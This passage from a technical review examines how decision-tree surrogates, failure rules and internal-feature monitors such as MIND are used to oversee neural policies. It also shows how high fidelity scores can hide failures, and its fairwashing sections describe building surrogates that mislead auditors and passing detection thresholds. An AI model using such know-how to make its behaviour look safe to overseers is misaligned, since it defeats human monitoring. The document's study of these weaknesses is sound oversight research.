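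Failure is harder to predict when people have to judge whether the output is acceptable. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) studied a system that writes captions for photographs. Crowd workers judged the system's captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. The paper's method, Pandora, fits decision trees to predict these judgments. A single tree based on the objects and activities in the images was right 59.7% of the time, hardly better than always predicting "satisfactory".

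Pandora's average accuracy rose to 75.6% when it first sorted the images into 30 topics and fitted a separate tree for each. However, some of that gain comes from the topics themselves. Workers were satisfied with 77.4% of the captions for pictures of trains, and the tree for trains was right 77.5% of the time, so its rules added almost nothing to knowing the topic. The tree for kitchens was more useful, since it was right 76.7% of the time in a topic where 58.6% of captions satisfied workers. All of these figures are rough because each topic had only 33 images on average.

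*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a method for image classifiers that reports two quantities for each leaf of a failure tree. The leaf error rate is the share of images in the leaf that the classifier gets wrong, which is the leaf's precision when used as a failure rule. Error coverage is the share of all errors that fall in the leaf, which is the rule's recall.

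Singla and colleagues give an example of why the usual scores can mislead. A classifier is wrong about 20% of images overall but about 45.4% of those in one leaf. With the usual labeling by majority, the tree never predicts a failure, and the paper puts both its precision and its recall at zero, although it has found a group with more than twice the normal error rate. They propose the average leaf error rate instead:

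average leaf error rate = sum over all leaves of (leaf error rate × error coverage)

In the example this is 29.1%, which is 9.1 percentage points above the overall rate. The coverages add up to one, so this figure is a weighted average of the leaves' error rates, and at least one leaf must have an error rate of 29.1% or higher.

The table gives four of their results for a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each rule uses a single feature. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

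| True class | Rule | Errors in the whole class | Leaf error rate | Error coverage | Errors among the remaining images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiger cat | No close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% | 36.9% |
| Hog | No pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% | 11.5% |
| Purse | No buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| Baseball | No stitch pattern | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

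The tiger cat rule has the highest precision, but the classifier still misclassifies more than a third of the images the rule doesn't flag. The classifier gets most of the images flagged by the baseball rule right, so that rule predicts individual failures poorly. But it is by far the best of the four for deciding which images need no further checking, because almost all the errors are among the images it flags.

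These rates describe the images that Singla and colleagues used to build the trees, so they may be somewhat optimistic for new images. Applying the rules also requires knowing the true class. An operator can't apply the rule "purse without a buckle" when the classifier has called the purse something else. Singla and colleagues therefore also grouped images by predicted class, and found useful rules less often. They counted a leaf as useful if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the group's and it contained more than 20% of the group's errors. With a single split, the top leaf met this standard for 59.6% of true classes and 21.1% of predicted classes. With trees three levels deep, the shares were 90.0% and 64.9%. The paper states that its rules are meant to guide engineers, not to predict failure.

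Fitting a tree also involves testing many possible splits, so some leaf may look bad by chance. In their work on sepsis prediction, Smith and colleagues guard against this by calculating an interval for the model's accuracy in each leaf. They report a problem only if one leaf's interval lies below those of the others. At one Atlanta hospital, they found a problem for ventilated patients under 45 who lived more than 3.35 miles away. At another, one leaf had lower accuracy than the rest, but the intervals overlapped, so they reported no problem.

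### The vocabulary problem

A tree can only split on features that are in its data. If the data do not include the condition that leads to failures, the tree will miss those failures or describe them with another feature that correlates with them. Suppose the warehouse robot's log does not record wet floors, but cleaners mop every evening at six. The tree may produce the rule "if the load is heavy and it is after 6 p.m., expect a failure". This rule may predict failures well until the cleaners change their schedule.

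Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in the scenario with the hidden car, where their best rule reached only 44.9%. The game sometimes put pedestrians close to the camera, and the network often mistook them for cars. Since the game supplied no data about pedestrians, no rule could include them. The researchers suspect this is why anchors gave the best rule in the other three scenarios but not in this one.

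The problem is worse for a policy that receives only pixels. A tree could split on the brightness of a single pixel, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from that rule, and it would stop working if the camera moved slightly. Someone has to supply more meaningful features, and every source of such features has drawbacks.

A simulator can list everything in a scene, but real scenes have to be described some other way. People can describe images by hand, but this is slow and can't be done while a robot is moving. Pandora's trees can use either crowd workers' descriptions or data from the captioning system itself, such as the words it detects in an image and its confidence in them. The trees for separate topics were right 78.6% of the time with the system's own data and 75.6% with the workers' descriptions. A live monitor could use the system's data because they are available during operation.

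The features in a rule don't have to be correct to help predict failures. One image captioning system detected a cat in 20% of images, although only 3.8% contained one, yet "cat" was among the features most informative about whether a caption would satisfy people. A rule that uses this feature mostly reflects the system's recognition errors, so an engineer who read it as a statement about cats would misunderstand it.

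*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) points out that Pandora also depends on its automatic sorting to find meaningful topics. The paper proposes collecting written reports from people, who can describe failures in their own words and notice things missing from the data. Developers would then have to turn those descriptions into features before a tree could use them.

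Barlow takes its features from a second neural network, trained to resist small changes to images because the features of such networks are easier to picture. The tree contains conditions such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641". A person looks at the images that activate the feature most strongly and decides that it means "buckle". In one study, 14 machine-learning practitioners each examined two groups of images, and four could not describe the features for one of their groups. Some features combined unrelated things, such as sky and wires.

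STARLA can form its groups for a policy that takes pixels as input, since it needs only the policy's reward estimates. Explaining the groups would be harder. For Cart-Pole, the researchers looked up the typical position, speed and angle in each group, but images don't come with such measurements.

### Rules over neurons and internal features

Features can also come from the network's own activity. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that records the activation of each neuron in a layer and fits a tree to those activations. The tree predicts whether an image has some recognizable property, such as the straight line in a handwritten 1, 4 or 7, rather than whether the network will fail. A path in the tree might give the rule "if neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94, the image contains a straight line".

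A single path is usually precise but covers only some of the images with the property. Formica and colleagues therefore join several paths with "or". Each image follows only one path through a tree, so the combined rule's recall is the sum of the paths' recalls. Precision can fall, because each path adds its own false alarms.

Combining the ten best paths raised average recall on test images, across 14 properties of handwritten digits, from 59.55% to 85.31% and lowered average precision from 99.72% to 98.83%. Recall rose most for the straight line, from 28.11% to 85.41%. The combined rules are much harder to read. A single path had about 20 conditions on average, and a combination built to reach 95% recall on the training images had about 780.

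Digit recognition is also an easy case. Formica and colleagues cite earlier results for single paths on two other vision networks. On TaxiNet, which guides aircraft along taxiways, average precision was 76.64% and recall was 61.88%. On YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector, they were 74.25% and 32.13%.

Recall matters if engineers want to build failure rules from such properties. Suppose the warehouse robot has only a camera, and a rule over its neurons detects wet floors with 85% recall. When the log recorded wet floors correctly, the rule "heavy load and wet floor" caught 600 of the 1,000 failures. With the neuron rule in place of the log, it would catch about 510 if the undetected wet floors are as dangerous as the detected ones, and its recall would fall from 60% to 51%.

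Kim and colleagues tried using neuron activity to improve their failure rules. This usually improved the rules for success but tended to make the rules for failure worse. They attribute this to failures having no clear pattern of neuron activity. The best pattern they found covered at most 27.6% of incorrect images in any scenario.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method for monitoring a policy's internal activity while the robot is working. MIND is designed for policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the policy's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To name each feature, it compares the feature with a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or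 "gripper about to close". A feature keeps its name only if, in new episodes, the concept is true at least 90% of the time that the feature is active.

MIND adds up weighted measures of how often each named feature has recently been active and raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold. It does not produce if-then rules, but because the score is a sum, an engineer can see which features contributed most. In one example, the policy prepared to close the gripper even though the feature for "gripper near the bowl" had not become active.

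The table compares MIND with a monitor that uses all of the policy's activity in one layer, without names. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The second number is the share of successful episodes with a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Named features | All activity |
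|---|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, simulated, Spatial tasks | 1.00 / 3% | 1.00 / 2% |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Object tasks | 0.89 / 5% | 0.91 / 7% |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Goal tasks | 0.92 / 5% | 0.92 / 7% |
| π0.5, simulated, four tasks | 0.99 / 3% | 0.99 / 6% |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, lifting a pot | 0.58 / 4% | 0.60 / 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, pressing a bell | 0.72 / 2% | 0.63 / 3% |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 / 13% | 0.74 / 13% |
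| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 / 0% | 0.61 / 13% |

In most of these tests, restricting the monitor to named features reduced its accuracy little or not at all. For π0.5 in simulation, the restricted monitor caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the other monitor. Half of its alarms came within 10 steps of the start of the failure, while the other monitor's median delay was 25 steps. It was therefore detecting failures that had already begun rather than predicting them, though this may still leave time to stop the robot.

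On the real robot, neither of these monitors was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little of each failure. A variant of MIND that the researchers had chosen in advance did better on the stove task, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

MIND's limited vocabulary also affects its explanations of failures. A language model turns the record of named features into a short note about what went wrong. The note named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, and in about a third of cases for π0.5 in simulation. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues therefore blame the list of concepts, which does not cover the phases of a task in enough detail to tell some failures apart.

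## What can a high fidelity score hide?

Precision and recall measure how well a failure rule works, while a policy surrogate is usually scored on fidelity, the share of tested states in which it agrees with the network. The tester chooses those states, and every disagreement counts the same. A tree can therefore have 98% fidelity and still be wrong about the network in every state that leads to a failure.

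### Four criteria for extracted rules

The usual criteria for extracted rules go back to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the common way to measure each of them:

- **Fidelity:** the share of test cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network.
- **Accuracy:** the share of test cases in which the rules give the correct answer.
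- **Consistency:** whether rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way, which is a form of repeatability.
- **Comprehensibility:** the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

A later review, *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), also lists completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. A tree covers every input, but a set of if-then rules may not.

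Fidelity and comprehensibility often conflict. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that converts a network completely into rules, so the full list always agrees with the network. A shorter list is easier to read but has lower fidelity. Most of the fidelity comes from the first few rules, so an engineer who shortens the list while trying to keep the score high will cut the rules for rare situations first.

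Keeping the rare cases can make a tree unreadable. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 leaves at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A reader can't check 4,200 rules with up to 20 conditions each, but can still learn something from the tree as a whole, for example that 18% of its splits concern the distance to the nearest target.

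### Faithful to the network or right about the task

Zhou points out that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, because the rules must either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity copy every mistake, so they are exactly as accurate as the network.

Whether to judge the rules by fidelity or accuracy depends on their purpose. According to Zhou, fidelity should be left out of the evaluation if the goal is an accurate, readable model to use instead of the network, and accuracy should be left out if the goal is to understand the network. In the second case, rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable, because they can't show how it really works.

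A tree that corrects a deployed network's mistakes gives too favorable a picture to an overseer who has to judge the network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), researchers copied neural policies into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On the simulated lunar lander, the tree performed much better than its network. They suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. An operator might well prefer to deploy this tree, but an overseer who studied its landings would see too few of the network's failures. On two simulated walking and running tasks, the trees earned much less reward than their networks, so they would make the networks look worse than they are.

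A surrogate can also miss what the network does well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with networks that predict a number, using the best linear approximation of each network as its surrogate. Fidelity here is an R² score:

λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) ÷ (variance of the network's predictions)

A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's predictions exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving the average of those predictions. The table shows results for predicting medical insurance costs. The last three rows use the same kind of score, but compare predictions with the real costs.

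| Comparison | R² |
|---|---:|
| Surrogate with the network (fidelity) | 0.92 |
| Network with real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained directly on the data, with real costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with real costs | 0.67 |

The network beats the simple linear model by 0.09, and the surrogate leaves about as much of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained (0.08). Most of what makes the network better can therefore lie in the part that the surrogate misses. As expected, the surrogate does worse than the direct linear model, since no linear model can beat the best linear fit on the data used for fitting, but the size of the gap is notable given a fidelity of 0.92.

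In another test, Eshbaugh trained networks to predict California house prices using districts in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on the poorest and richest tenths as well. In the middle range, the network's typical error was 0.519 and the surrogate's was 0.718. In the richest tenth, the network became less accurate than the surrogate, with an error of 0.927 compared with 0.841. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle range and almost the same in the richest tenth, so it did not reflect this reversal.

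These surrogates are linear models rather than trees, and they predict numbers rather than actions, but the distinction still matters for policies. A neural controller's advantage over a simple rule may come from a few difficult states, where a simple tree is most likely to lose detail.

### How much disagreement fits into a small region

Suppose a tree has overall fidelity F, and let R be a region that contains a share P(R) of the test states. The overall disagreement, 1 − F, is the sum of the disagreement inside and outside the region, each weighted by its share of states:

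1 − F = P(R) × (disagreement inside R) + (1 − P(R)) × (disagreement outside R)

The last term can't be negative. If it is zero, all disagreement falls inside R, which gives the highest possible value there:

disagreement inside R ≤ (1 − F) ÷ P(R), and never more than 1

For a tree with 98% fidelity and a region with 1% of the states, the formula gives an upper bound on disagreement of 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, or 200%. Disagreement can't exceed 100%, so the tree could disagree with the policy in every state in this region. To guarantee at most 10% disagreement there, 1 − F must be no more than 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the tree needs an overall fidelity of at least 99.9%.

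The table gives the highest possible disagreement for other combinations.

| Region's share of states | F = 90% | F = 95% | F = 98% | F = 99% | F = 99.9% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Craven's elevator tree agreed with its network in 89.4% of states under downward traffic. With that score, the tree could still disagree everywhere in a region that holds up to 10.6% of the states. Craven found that most of the disagreements fell where the network rated the available actions almost equally, which is much better than the worst case. He had to examine the disagreements to learn this, because the score doesn't show where they fall.

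R can also be the set of states in which the network chooses badly. If these make up 1% of the total, a tree with 98% fidelity could choose well in all of them. An approver who read only the tree would then see none of the network's bad choices.

Even a trivial rule can have high fidelity while missing every instance of a rare action. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps its speed in 95% of states and brakes in the other 5%. The rule "always keep speed" has 95% fidelity but is wrong every time the robot brakes. A tester should therefore compare any fidelity score with the score for always predicting the most common action.

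*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) records 1,000 episodes from each policy and fits trees and linear models to the recorded choices. In an extreme case, one policy for the video game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action at every step of its recorded episodes. A surrogate that always names this action would have perfect fidelity on those episodes but give no information about what the policy might do in other states. Qian and colleagues argue that training on visited states keeps a surrogate faithful to the policy's actual behavior. That is reasonable for ordinary operation, but the fidelity score then gives very little weight to rare states and none to unvisited ones.

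### From single steps to whole runs

Fidelity usually refers to one decision at a time, while a failure is the outcome of a whole episode. If the tree and the network agree with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, then

chance of no disagreement in T steps = pᵀ

If a tree agrees with the network 99% of the time at each step, and disagreements are independent, the chance that it agrees throughout a 200-step run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The tree would disagree at least once in about 87% of runs, with an average of two disagreements per run. A 90% chance of no disagreement in 200 steps would require about 99.95% agreement per step.

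Real steps aren't independent, because a robot that is in an unusual state now will probably still be in one a moment later. Suppose disagreements always come in blocks of 20 steps. A run of 200 steps has ten blocks, each with a 1% chance of disagreement, so about 90% of runs contain none. The fidelity score and the average of two disagreements per run are the same as if the steps were independent, but all the disagreements fall in about one run in ten, where the tree disagrees with the policy for at least 20 steps in a row.

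The calculation also assumes that the network is in control and the tree only predicts its choices. If the tree takes control, the first action that differs from the network's may lead to states where the two agree less often, a problem DAgger is designed to reduce. A tester should report whether the network or the tree was in control when the states were recorded.

An ordinary fidelity score also counts a harmless disagreement in an empty aisle the same as a dangerous one near a shelf. VIPER's weights account for this difference during training.

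### Equal returns and different failures

Fidelity ignores the consequences of a disagreement, so many researchers also compare returns, the total reward that the tree and the network earn. Fidelity can be high when returns are low, and vice versa. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a linear surrogate for the game Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9% fidelity but performed poorly, while a tree for Road Runner had superior performance with only 54.7% fidelity. The paper concludes that fidelity reflects agreement with the policy, not success at the task.

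A tree can earn the same return as the policy it copies and still behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a neural policy that balances a pole on a cart by applying smoothly varying forces. The tree copied from it matched the network's return, keeping the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. However, the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed force levels, which engineers call chattering. On a real machine, chattering could wear out a motor that the network's smooth control would not. An engineer who used the tree to look for the network's failures would then find one that the network doesn't have.

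Fifty successes are also weak evidence about rare failures. A controller that fails in 5% of episodes has about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

For oversight, the most relevant comparison is whether the tree and the network fail in the same episodes. To find out, an engineer can start both controllers from the same conditions and record the outcomes. Suppose that the warehouse network and its tree each control the robot in 100,000 such episodes:

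| | Tree succeeds | Tree fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network succeeds | 98,300 | 700 | 99,000 |
| Network fails | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The network and the tree each fail in 1% of episodes, so their average returns could be the same. Their outcomes match in 98.6% of episodes. But the tree fails in only 300 of the 1,000 episodes in which the network fails. Someone who watched the tree to learn about the network's failures would miss 70% of them, and 70% of the failures they saw would be in episodes where the network succeeds.

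This comparison is harder when the environment is random, because the same network may fail in one run and succeed in the next from identical starting conditions, if another vehicle moves differently, for instance. The engineer then has to run both controllers several times from each start and compare failure rates, or use the same random events for both.

### Surrogates built to look fair

The misleading trees described so far arose by accident, but research on fairness also examines surrogates built to mislead. Fairwashing means presenting an unfair model as fair, for example by explaining it with a surrogate that is fairer than the model. Researchers usually study a scenario in which a group of people complain about a company's automated decisions, and an auditor asks the company for a readable model that explains the decisions.

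Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, introduced a method for producing such surrogates as short rule lists. An honest method would look for a list that copies the model's decisions with few rules. Theirs minimizes

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where β sets how much weight fairness gets, and λ (unrelated to Eshbaugh's score) penalizes long lists. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favorable prediction. The method produces many rule lists, and a dishonest company can pick the most convenient.

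The researchers tried this on two models. For each one, they kept only the rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, then chose the list with the highest fidelity.

| Prediction | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Whether an offender will reoffend within two years | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

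An auditing tool then ranked the features by their influence on the predictions. Gender ranked second in the income model but last in the rule list that supposedly explained that model. Race ranked fifth in the reoffending model and thirteenth in its explanation.

Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighborhood in the data showed a clear difference between men and women. For each woman, the method found a rule list that gave the same decision as the model and was completely fair among similar people.

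*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study that covered four datasets, four types of model and four measures of unfairness. Its surrogates were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression (a weighted sum of features turned into a probability). The last column gives the fidelity of logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model they explained.

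| Dataset | Prediction | Unfairness of the original models | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | 0.06–0.17 | above 92% |
| Marketing | Customer takes out a term deposit | 0.04–0.13 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 0.14–0.31 | above 81% |
| Default Credit | Failure to pay a credit card bill | 0.01–0.04 | above 90% |

The fairness constraint lowered the surrogates' fidelity only slightly. The results for Default Credit are the least striking because the original models were already close to fair by these measures, so halving their unfairness changed little. The original models were most unfair on COMPAS, and fidelity was lowest there.

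Most of the manipulated surrogates in the study would have escaped notice even if an auditor had tested them on people whose data played no part in building them. The study found similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on this new data, although some surrogates lost a good deal of fidelity.

The surrogates often matched other models too. One surrogate for a neural network on the Adult Income data had 95% fidelity to that network, and 94%, 95% and 93% fidelity to three other types of model trained for the same task. A company could therefore replace its model and keep using the old explanation. The surrogates did not transfer well for every combination of model and fairness limit, but they did so often enough that Aïvodji and colleagues consider a change in fidelity an unreliable sign of manipulation.

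An example helps to explain why the deception reduces fidelity so little. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a model approves 30% of one and 14% of the other, a gap of 16 percentage points. A surrogate copies every decision, except that it approves another 8% of the disadvantaged group. This halves the gap to 8 points, but the surrogate's fidelity is still 96%, because those people make up only 4% of the total.

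All these experiments used classifiers that make decisions about people, not policies that control robots. It is an inference that a summary could hide a policy's failures in the same way it hides unfairness, but the arithmetic supports it. If a network fails to brake in 1% of states, a tree that wrongly shows it braking in those states loses one percentage point of fidelity. A developer who wanted a clean-looking tree could easily accept that loss. Even without that intent, a limit on the tree's size can remove the same 1%.

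The experiments can't show how easily a developer could build such a tree for a real policy. The tree would have to misdescribe the network in the dangerous region and match it closely elsewhere, using only a few readable conditions. This should be easy if one condition separates the region from the rest, and harder if the region has a complicated shape.

### Fidelity by region

The most direct remedy is to report fidelity separately for the regions that matter. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, use this idea to detect fairwashing. For each group of people, their method, FRAUD-Detect, calculates the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves and the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves instead. These shares should be similar in both groups unless the surrogate hides unfairness, in which case it must make different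 errors in each group. The method raises an alarm if a measure of this difference exceeds a threshold.

When the researchers built trees to explain one type of model on COMPAS, halving the trees' unfairness quadrupled the measure. The auditor needs only the company's past decisions and the ability to query the surrogate, so the company doesn't have to reveal its model.

FRAUD-Detect depends heavily on the threshold the auditor chooses. On COMPAS, one model had a gap of 0.214 between the groups. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the test could still pass it with a high-fidelity surrogate that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate the company could get past the test had a gap of 0.107. The paper describes FRAUD-Detect as robust to such a company, but this holds only if the threshold is strict.

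A strict threshold may also lead to false accusations, because honest surrogates make errors too. The paper proves that an imperfect surrogate understates a model's unfairness even when its errors are the same in both groups:

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (share of approvals copied − share of refusals turned into approvals)

If the surrogate copies 90% of approvals and wrongly approves 5% of refusals in every group, a gap of 0.20 between two groups' approval rates appears as 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.17. So a surrogate can misstate the difference between groups even when its fidelity is equal in each.

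For a policy, the groups would be regions of states, such as heavy loads on wet floors. The tester must know which regions to check, whereas a fairness auditor can usually start from legally protected groups. Failure rules can help because each one already defines a region where the network often fails, so the tester can calculate the policy surrogate's fidelity there without fitting anything new. But this leaves out regions where nobody has yet seen a failure.

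Another way to divide the states is by the surrogate's leaves. *ReasonX* (2026) estimates each leaf's fidelity, which is the probability that the original model makes the same prediction as the leaf. An operator can then see, for example, that one rule matches the network 99% of the time and another only 70%. These estimates become unreliable when a tree has many leaves. The study with about 4,200 leaves per tree measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out states, an average of fewer than five per leaf. A leaf's high average can also hide disagreements in a small dangerous area within it.

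### Sampling near failures

A random sample of 20,000 states includes about 200 from a region that makes up 1% of the total, which is enough for a rough estimate, but only about 20 from a region that makes up 0.1%. The tester can deliberately collect more states from a rare region. With a simulator, for example, the tester can start the robot with a heavy load on a wet floor as often as necessary and record the network's action each time.

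A tester may need only a small number of states from inside the region. If the tree and the network disagreed in 10% of the region's states, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 29 independent states would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. So 29 agreements in a row are reasonable evidence that disagreement is below 10%. To reach the same conclusion from the overall score, the tester would need a fidelity of 99.9%. Showing that disagreement in the region is below 1% would take about 300 agreements in a row. The states should come from separate episodes, since neighboring states in a single run are too similar to count as independent evidence.

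Sampling of this kind has some drawbacks:

- The tester can sample only near failures that somebody has found or imagined.
- Invented states may be unrealistic, as Craven found with TREPAN's artificial inputs on the telephone data.
- The mixed sample no longer reflects normal use. To get the overall fidelity, the tester has to weight each region by its real share of states, which may be uncertain.
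- If the engineer also trains on the extra states, a tree of limited size may describe the dangerous region better and ordinary operation worse.

Who picks the test states also matters. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies companies that manipulate the data on which an auditor measures fairness. On one dataset, the manipulation could escape statistical tests when the sample contained 10% of the original data, but not 20%. Some kinds of manipulation were easy to detect at any sample size, while others went undetected on several datasets. A developer who supplies both the tree and the test states could similarly leave out awkward regions, so an approver should choose at least some of the states independently.

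### Checking agreement during operation

A system can also compare the tree with the policy each time it explains an action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It fits a decision tree to a policy, follows the tree's path for the current state, and gives the conditions on that path to a language model, which writes an explanation in plain English. If the tree and the policy choose different actions, the system gives no explanation.

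Over 5,000 episodes, the tree chose the same action as the original policy 77.9% of the time in Pac-Man and 75.0% of the time in BabyAI, a game in which an agent must find an object on a grid. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, agreement ranged from 82.9% to 100%, depending on the agent and its strategy. If users asked about every step in BabyAI, the system would withhold about a quarter of its explanations. Without the check, those explanations would have given reasons for an action that the policy did not take.

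Checking the tree's action against the network's takes little compute, because the network has already chosen its action and the tree needs only a few comparisons. But if explanations are withheld whenever the two disagree, and disagreements cluster near failures, an operator will get explanations throughout normal operation and none when something is about to go wrong. Engineers can record the states where explanations are missing. A cluster of these states marks a region where the tree needs more detail or where people shouldn't rely on it.

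Agreement on the action doesn't show that the tree and the network base it on the same inputs. The tree may predict braking because the load is heavy, while the network brakes because it has detected a person. The two would agree until a person appeared in front of a robot with a light load. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the explanations represent the policy's actual decision process.

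Correct predictions can coexist with a wrong explanation. In one experiment, the agents followed a fixed route and ignored both victims and rubble. A language model given examples of their states and actions, but not the tree, predicted the next action correctly in 65% of cases but never identified the reason for it. It detected the north-south pattern of movement but explained the actions as attempts to rescue people.

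For some systems, an engineer doesn't need a surrogate. *STACHE* (2025) explains a single action by querying the policy about nearby states. It finds the connected set of states in which the policy chooses the same action, and the smallest changes to the state that would make it choose another. For example, it might find that the warehouse robot would keep its speed at any load up to 25 kg but brake at 26 kg. The explanation has 100% fidelity because every answer comes from the policy itself.

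The method works only for environments with discrete states, and each explanation covers only the surroundings of one state. In the experiments, the regions where a capable policy's behavior stayed constant were small for actions that need precision, such as picking something up, and larger for moving around. An overseer could look for fragile behavior where regions are unexpectedly small. But the size of a region doesn't show whether the action is right, since a policy can make the same mistake across a large region.

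## Do the reported scores hold when failures are rare and conditions change?

Accuracy, the share of episodes that a rule classifies correctly, is a poor guide when failures are rare. In the warehouse example, the rule "heavy load and wet floor" correctly classifies 600 failures and 98,100 successes, which is 98.7% of all episodes. The rule "the robot never fails" has a higher accuracy, 99.0%, although it identifies no failures.

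Precision and recall avoid this problem, but precision depends on how common failures were in the test data. A reader has to recalculate precision for a system that fails less often.

### Precision at realistic failure rates

STARLA's Cart-Pole trees had a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.90%, on data in which half of the episodes were failures. Suppose the data contained 10,000 failures and 10,000 successes. A tree with these scores flags 9,890 of the failures. If they make up 98.75% of everything it flags, it flags about 10,015 episodes in total, so about 125 are false alarms. That is 1.25% of the successes. For any other base rate,

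precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of successes that the rule flags. If 1% of 100,000 episodes fail, the tree catches 989 of the 1,000 failures and raises about 1,240 false alarms, so its precision is 44%. The same calculation for Mountain Car gives a false alarm rate of about 3.6%.

| Share of episodes that fail | Precision, Cart-Pole | Precision, Mountain Car |
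|---|---:|---:|
| 50% (as tested) | 98.75% | 96.25% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 44% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 2.5% |

The Cart-Pole tree could reach 90% precision when 1% of episodes fail only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 900 successful episodes, instead of one in 80.

The calculation combines the median precision with the median recall, although these may come from different runs of the search. It also assumes that the tree would catch the same share of failures, and flag the same share of successes, in ordinary use. This is doubtful because all the failures in the test data came from the search. *FailBench* (2026), which compares methods for judging whether a robot succeeded, describes a similar problem: a detector can score well on artificially constructed failures by recognizing traces of how they were made.

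The second assumption matters even more for the episodes the tree doesn't flag. If 1% of episodes fail and the tree flags 98.9% of those failures, only about one unflagged episode in 8,900 would fail. If the tree flagged just 60% of ordinary failures, the figure would be one in 245.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a failure predictor works at more realistic failure rates. It learns a model of how an agent and its environment behave, then uses episodes simulated with that model to score how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition. The method doesn't produce readable rules, but base rates affect it in the same way as they affect trees and rules. The last column below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking would score the same as the failure rate.

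| Task | Failure rate | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parking a car | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Driving a small car on a track | 12.8% | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The predictor separates failures from successes about equally well on all three tasks, but most of its alarms on the parking task would be false. It is still useful to testers. When ten of these predictors together guided a search, an average of 14.5 of the 50 parking situations it proposed led to new failures, compared with 0.5 for random testing.

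### How much a few test cases can show

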